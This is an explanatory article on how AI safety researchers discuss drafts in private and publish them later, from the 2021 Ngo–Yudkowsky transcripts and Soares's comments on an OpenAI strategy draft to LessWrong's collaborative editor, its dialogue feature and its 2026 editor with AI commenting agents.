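Another commenter calculated roughly how much each kind of work would be affected. More than ten times as many people were working directly on capabilities as on safety, so if both groups were equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed that work up by less than 10 per cent. Ending publication, by contrast, might slow safety research by half. The figure of half was only a guess, and an average is a poor guide to the effect of a rare, very important result. Someone replied with the example of reinforcement learning from human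 feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and helped OpenAI turn text predictors into a widely useful product. The commenter who had done the calculation was sceptical of the example.

Leake later explained that she wanted people to weigh the effects of publishing, because many published by default. That position is easier to defend than the post's title. One critic suggested that small research groups share work internally, consider the risks and release it in stages, as many alignment organisations already did.

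### What companies still keep closed

No recent source counts how much discussion still takes place in private drafts. Recent accounts by safety researchers mostly concern AI companies, where an employer may decide what becomes public. Transformer reported that around 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and similar companies began to restrict what staff could publish and post. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts, mostly for how they would look. Researchers who expected a refusal might not start a project, leaving no draft to discuss.

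The same pressure affects what researchers say aloud. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau urged people at AI companies to speak openly if they would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence to the current race. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that candour in internal channels could achieve much the same with less risk, and that audiences should assume that anyone who represents a large company in public is not fully speaking their mind. A former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher recalled a "vague miasma of fear" about talking publicly, although in hindsight there had often been nothing concrete to fear. Dai had heard doubts in private in 2019 that never appeared in print, and these accounts suggest that some researchers still had reason to keep their doubts private.

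The restrictions also cover evidence that outsiders would need to argue back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and evaluate most advanced models, especially those used only in-house. In November, *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reported that participants from industry relied heavily on internal safety evaluations, which companies rarely share or open to outside scrutiny.

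Private discussions can admit some outsiders without publishing everything. *Has private AGI research made independent safety research* discusses giving independent researchers access to a lab's private knowledge without making them employees. This resembles Dai's first option, but perhaps few academics would accept, since they want to publish. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a ladder of partial disclosure for research evidence. On one rung, researchers share sensitive material only with vetted people who will try to replicate the work. On another, they publicly record that they are withholding something and why, and release it once the risk has fallen. Had there been such a record for the governance documents, Dai could have learned about them without a tip.

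## Attempts to open up draft discussion, 2021 to 2026

In a 2019 answer to *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*, Raemon wrote that Google Docs mainly lacked a button to publish a draft's comments along with the finished text. He added that the LessWrong team was looking into making the site's posts work more like Google Docs, so that organisations could write their internal documents on LessWrong and share them later with much less trouble. He called this "a big chunk of work" and did not promise it soon. Before LessWrong announced such an editor, the participants in one private debate published their documents with the comments included.

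### Publishing private exchanges afterwards

In September 2021 Richard Ngo, the researcher whom people sometimes credit with Dai's question, debated the difficulty of AI alignment with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. The two argued in an online chat, then continued in Google Docs with several others. Late that year the participants published the chats and documents as transcripts, with different colours for chat, Google Doc text and inline comments. Each comment appears after the passage it refers to, with the commenter's name and the date.

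One of the documents was a statement of Ngo's views, which he shared on 25 September. He wrote that AIs might pass many versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, "while still being a long way from AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Yudkowsky commented, "Unrestricted passing of the Turing Test happens after the world ends." Ngo replied four days later, proposing to measure how demanding a version of the test was and asking for the highest scores an AI could plausibly reach before the world ended.

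A longer thread in the same document is closer to what Dai feared losing. Ngo had guessed how much effort various government measures against AI risk would take. Yudkowsky objected that banning AI would be far harder than banning chemical weapons, and about as hard as banning advanced metal-forging. Carl Shulman, another researcher, agreed about chemical weapons but not about metal-forging. He wrote that a ban would be vastly easier to enforce if dangerous AI needed much more computing power than people used at the time, because the most advanced chips all came from a single supply chain. Yudkowsky "updated somewhat" in response. The two then discussed how long the world would take to replace ASML, the company that makes the machines essential for producing those chips, and agreed that two years was too short and ten probably enough. Ngo's text contained none of this, and an ordinary article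 based on it might have left out the exchange.

The transcripts also show why publishing comments is awkward. Yudkowsky asked what Ngo meant by "oracle AGI", and Ngo then rewrote the passage without the word "oracle", so the published comment refers to a term that is no longer in the text. Several comments by the researcher Beth Barnes are labelled as referring to an earlier draft. Rob Bensinger of MIRI added a note for readers unfamiliar with the unilateralist's curse. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, wrote that others could share his document of comments without asking him, provided they respected any limits on sharing the debate itself. But he suspected that the debate would need "a strong distillation step" before it was coherent enough to publish.

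Concern about infohazards still limited the discussion. Yudkowsky would not list the abilities that systems like GPT-3 lacked, because he thought a convincing and correct list would not benefit the world. Ngo asked how they could make progress without creating infohazards. Publishing the transcripts saved many comments that would otherwise have stayed private, which was the aim of Dai's fourth question. But it did not change who could take part while participants were still revising their views.

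In early 2023 Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, published his comments on a draft of "Planning for AGI and beyond", a post about OpenAI's strategy that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had shown him. Soares placed each comment between the draft passage and the final wording, with Altman's cuts in red and additions in blue. He left out some of the draft at Altman's request, and said he did not want to spread "someone's old private drafts across the internet". As a result, a few of his comments respond to sentences that readers can't see.

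Both versions are available, so readers can see what a comment may have changed. Altman's draft said that OpenAI would release weaker systems first to "avoid" a situation with only one chance to get things right. Soares doubted that this would help, and in the final post "avoid" became "minimize". Soares also wrote that capabilities were running far ahead of alignment, and Altman added a sentence about the importance of increasing the ratio of safety progress to capability progress. Other people may have raised the same points, so these changes are weak evidence of Soares's influence. Soares thought that Altman had made room for more views without engaging enough with the arguments to change his own. He had hoped for a back-and-forth and did not get one. This case suggests that commenters can't count on much of a reply, despite the promise that Thrasymachus saw in sharing a draft.

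Soares's case also complicates the idea that people speak more freely in private. He suspected that his comments on the draft had been too gentle, and wrote blunter versions for publication. Where the draft said that OpenAI was becoming more cautious, he commented only "+1" in private, but added in public that the company seemed to be "on track to get everyone killed". Perhaps someone invited to comment on a powerful person's draft has reasons to be polite that matter less in a public post. An author who agrees to publication also risks making a bad impression. In the replies, one reader found it inspiring that Altman had asked for criticism, but another found it scary how blasé he seemed.

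### LessWrong's collaborative editor

In early 2022 LessWrong released a test version of the editor that Raemon had mentioned. Several people could work on a post at once, leave inline comments and suggest edits, and the author could decide who was allowed to view, comment or edit. The editor saved the text automatically and kept earlier versions. Ruby, who announced it, said that the popularity of Google Docs was good evidence of demand. Authors commonly wrote a draft there, asked a few friends or collaborators for feedback, revised it and copied the result to LessWrong. Ruby saw four drawbacks in this:

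1. Copying and reformatting the text took extra work.
2. Feedback and publication became separate stages, with a hard break between them.
3. Google Docs did not support LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting mathematics.
4. Valuable comments on the draft never reached the wider world.

Ruby said the new editor dealt with the first three. Only people with permission could see the inline comments, and only in editing mode. The team had not yet found a way to publish them with the post, but would look into it. Dai had thought in 2019 that comments on LessWrong's shared drafts could later become public, but three years later this was still impossible, at least for inline comments.

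With no break between feedback and publication, invited readers could now keep commenting and suggesting changes after a post was live, and the author could then update the public version. Raemon had found it awkward to revise a published post, and this made it easier. But public readers still couldn't see what the invited readers had objected to.

The editor was less useful for reaching commenters who stayed away from public forums, because everyone who opened a shared draft needed a LessWrong account. One user said they used Google Docs partly to get comments from people outside LessWrong, some of whom disliked making accounts. The team replied that signing up took about ten seconds, but later agreed that access without an account would be better. Ruby also hoped to run a writing and research workshop for newcomers, in which students would get comments from one another and from mentors.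 This would have given some of them a way into draft discussion without needing existing contacts, but it is unclear whether the workshop took place.

The early replies were warm, and several were mainly about LaTeX. One user had assumed the editor would be much worse than writing in Google Docs and copying the text over, until they noticed that it handled mathematics. A writer of very mathematical posts planned to stay with other software because LessWrong was too slow to display formulas after each edit. Another user wanted shared folders for the research group Apart Research, so its members wouldn't have to keep a list of links to their drafts elsewhere. There seems to be no public count of how many authors moved their drafts to LessWrong.

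In *The Problem With Google Docs*, Steve Newman, one of the creators of Google Docs, writes that people can use the software to edit a document together but have to organise the conversation around it some other way. He thinks this separation helps explain why good information about fast-moving subjects such as AI is so hard to find. LessWrong's editor put the draft and the public post in one place, but readers still couldn't see most of the conversation about the draft.

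### Dialogues

LessWrong made its next attempt in October 2023, when it let all its users create dialogues, which are written conversations between a few invited people who may publish the result. According to *Announcing Dialogues*, Google Docs inspired the design. Participants type into the same page and can see each other's writing in real time. They can't edit each other's words directly, but they can suggest changes for the other person to accept or reject.

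The dialogue format addressed several of the complaints from 2019. Participants explain their ideas to one particular person, which may spare them some of the polishing that put Gloor off commenting in public. Two people can write live, as Shah and TurnTrout did in their private chat. Nobody else can interrupt, though readers can leave ordinary comments once the dialogue is published.

Habryka advised users to ask a friend, a colleague or an author they knew for a dialogue that they could ideally publish at the end. He thought a good number of people would find a long private conversation worth their time only if it was later published. This is nearly the opposite of ESRogs's point about people not wanting to go on record. Both can be true of different people, or of the same person at different stages of an idea. Habryka suggested publishing after three or four substantial exchanges and continuing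 in public if readers were interested. He also used the format for conversations that he never meant to publish.

Inline comments let many readers of a Google Doc discuss different sentences separately, which a dialogue doesn't allow. One user said that a dialogue was like an ordinary chat that the participants plan to publish, and missed being able to branch off, go back and see all the topics at once. Like Shah's chat, a dialogue may also leave out reasoning that the two participants share but a newcomer needs. The format suits two people who want to explore a disagreement, but an author who wants a draft checked line by line still needs inline comments.

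Users also had to find partners. About ten dialogues had taken place before the announcement, and at least one member of LessWrong's team took part in each of the five it listed as examples. On 16 November 2023 the team added a matching system, which the system's lead developer described in *New LessWrong feature*. Each user saw a list of the people they had most upvoted in the previous 18 months, with how often they had agreed and what those people wrote about, and could tick anyone they wanted to talk to. The other person learned who had ticked them only if the interest was mutual. The site then asked both for topics and opened a dialogue. The developer compared this to corridor conversations at a conference, which are often more valuable than the talks but usually benefit only the people present, whereas others could read a published dialogue.

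Secret ticks should make it less embarrassing to approach someone, and that embarrassment is much like Dai's fear of commenting badly in front of strangers. But one user thought the secrecy was a mistake, since it replaced a clear message with a notification that did not say who was interested or why. Another said they would never message their top matches, who all knew much more than they did, for fear of distracting them from useful research. The list also favoured people whom the user had already noticed, a weakness it shared with Thrasymachus's route into private discussion. A user who got a notification pointed out that it might have come from someone they had never interacted with and had no way of matching.

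The Effective Altruism Forum adopted the dialogue format within weeks. According to *Introducing dialogues donation debate week* (2023), any participant could publish a finished dialogue there, so participants who wanted a say over publication had to agree on that among themselves.

The best evidence of how far dialogues spread comes from LessWrong's yearly survey. LessWrong's *Surveys* page dates the 2023 questionnaire to 2 December, about two months after the launch. Screwtape, who ran the survey, asked which of the site's features people already knew how to use. He reported that only about 20 per cent of those who answered knew how to start a dialogue, although the button was directly below the one for writing a new post. Of the 558 people who took the survey, 389 answered this question. If most of the others skipped it because they knew none of the features, the true share was nearer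 14 per cent. On the other hand, more than 40 per cent of respondents had never posted or commented, so they had little reason to learn. The survey did not measure how many people had held a dialogue.

It is harder to tell whether people still use the dialogue feature. LessWrong's *Dialogue format* page is a poor guide because it includes invented conversations, such as one that Yudkowsky posted in 2008, before the feature existed. There seems to be no public count of how many dialogues people have started or published since 2023.

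### The editor of 2026

In March 2026 LessWrong replaced the software behind its editor. During an earlier trial, the team had said that shared documents sometimes became "mysteriously corrupted" in the old software, and that it could prevent this more easily in software it fully controlled. It also rejected a more widely used alternative, partly because it could not find a version with suggested edits, a feature Raemon had praised in Google Docs. Posts now save continuously while the writer is online, and authors can still share drafts for others to comment on or edit.

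The announcement, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026), does not mention any way to publish a draft's inline comments with the finished post. It presents new tools for AI systems, settings and layout, so such a function could still exist elsewhere on the site. But the team had wanted this feature since 2019 and would likely have mentioned it, so the fourth drawback on Ruby's list was probably still unsolved.

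The main new source of comments is AI. An author can give an AI agent a link to a draft, and the agent can leave inline comments and suggested edits, much as an invited reader would in a Google Doc. An agent with comment-only permission can't change the text, and the author accepts or rejects each suggestion. One team member wrote that anyone writing serious work was arguably making a mistake by not asking an AI for suggestions, and that the team had built the feature for this purpose.

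An AI reader removes some of the social difficulties that people described in 2019. It doesn't need to belong to a draft-sharing network, and the author risks no embarrassment in front of colleagues. But its comments stay in the private draft, as other readers' comments do, and it can't do what Shulman did for Yudkowsky unless it points out something the people in the discussion have missed. If authors rely on AI for early criticism, they may invite fewer people to comment, which would give newcomers fewer chances to join a network. There is no evidence yet that this has happened.

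LessWrong treats AI comments on a draft very differently from AI writing in a post. Authors may use AI for research and light editing, but must put text that an AI wrote or substantially revised in a labelled block. The team reasoned that readers want to know what the writer believes, and that an author who publishes an AI's sentence may be unable to defend it. Many replies were about this rule. Neel Nanda often dictates his posts and has an AI turn the recording into a draft. He worried that he would have to label several widely read pieces as AI writing, until the team told him they were fine.

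The replies contain much less about sharing drafts, and LessWrong gave no figures on this. One user found the new editor "full of bugs". They could not switch back from Markdown, a simple way of typing formatted text, and published an article that day with fewer links and italics than usual.
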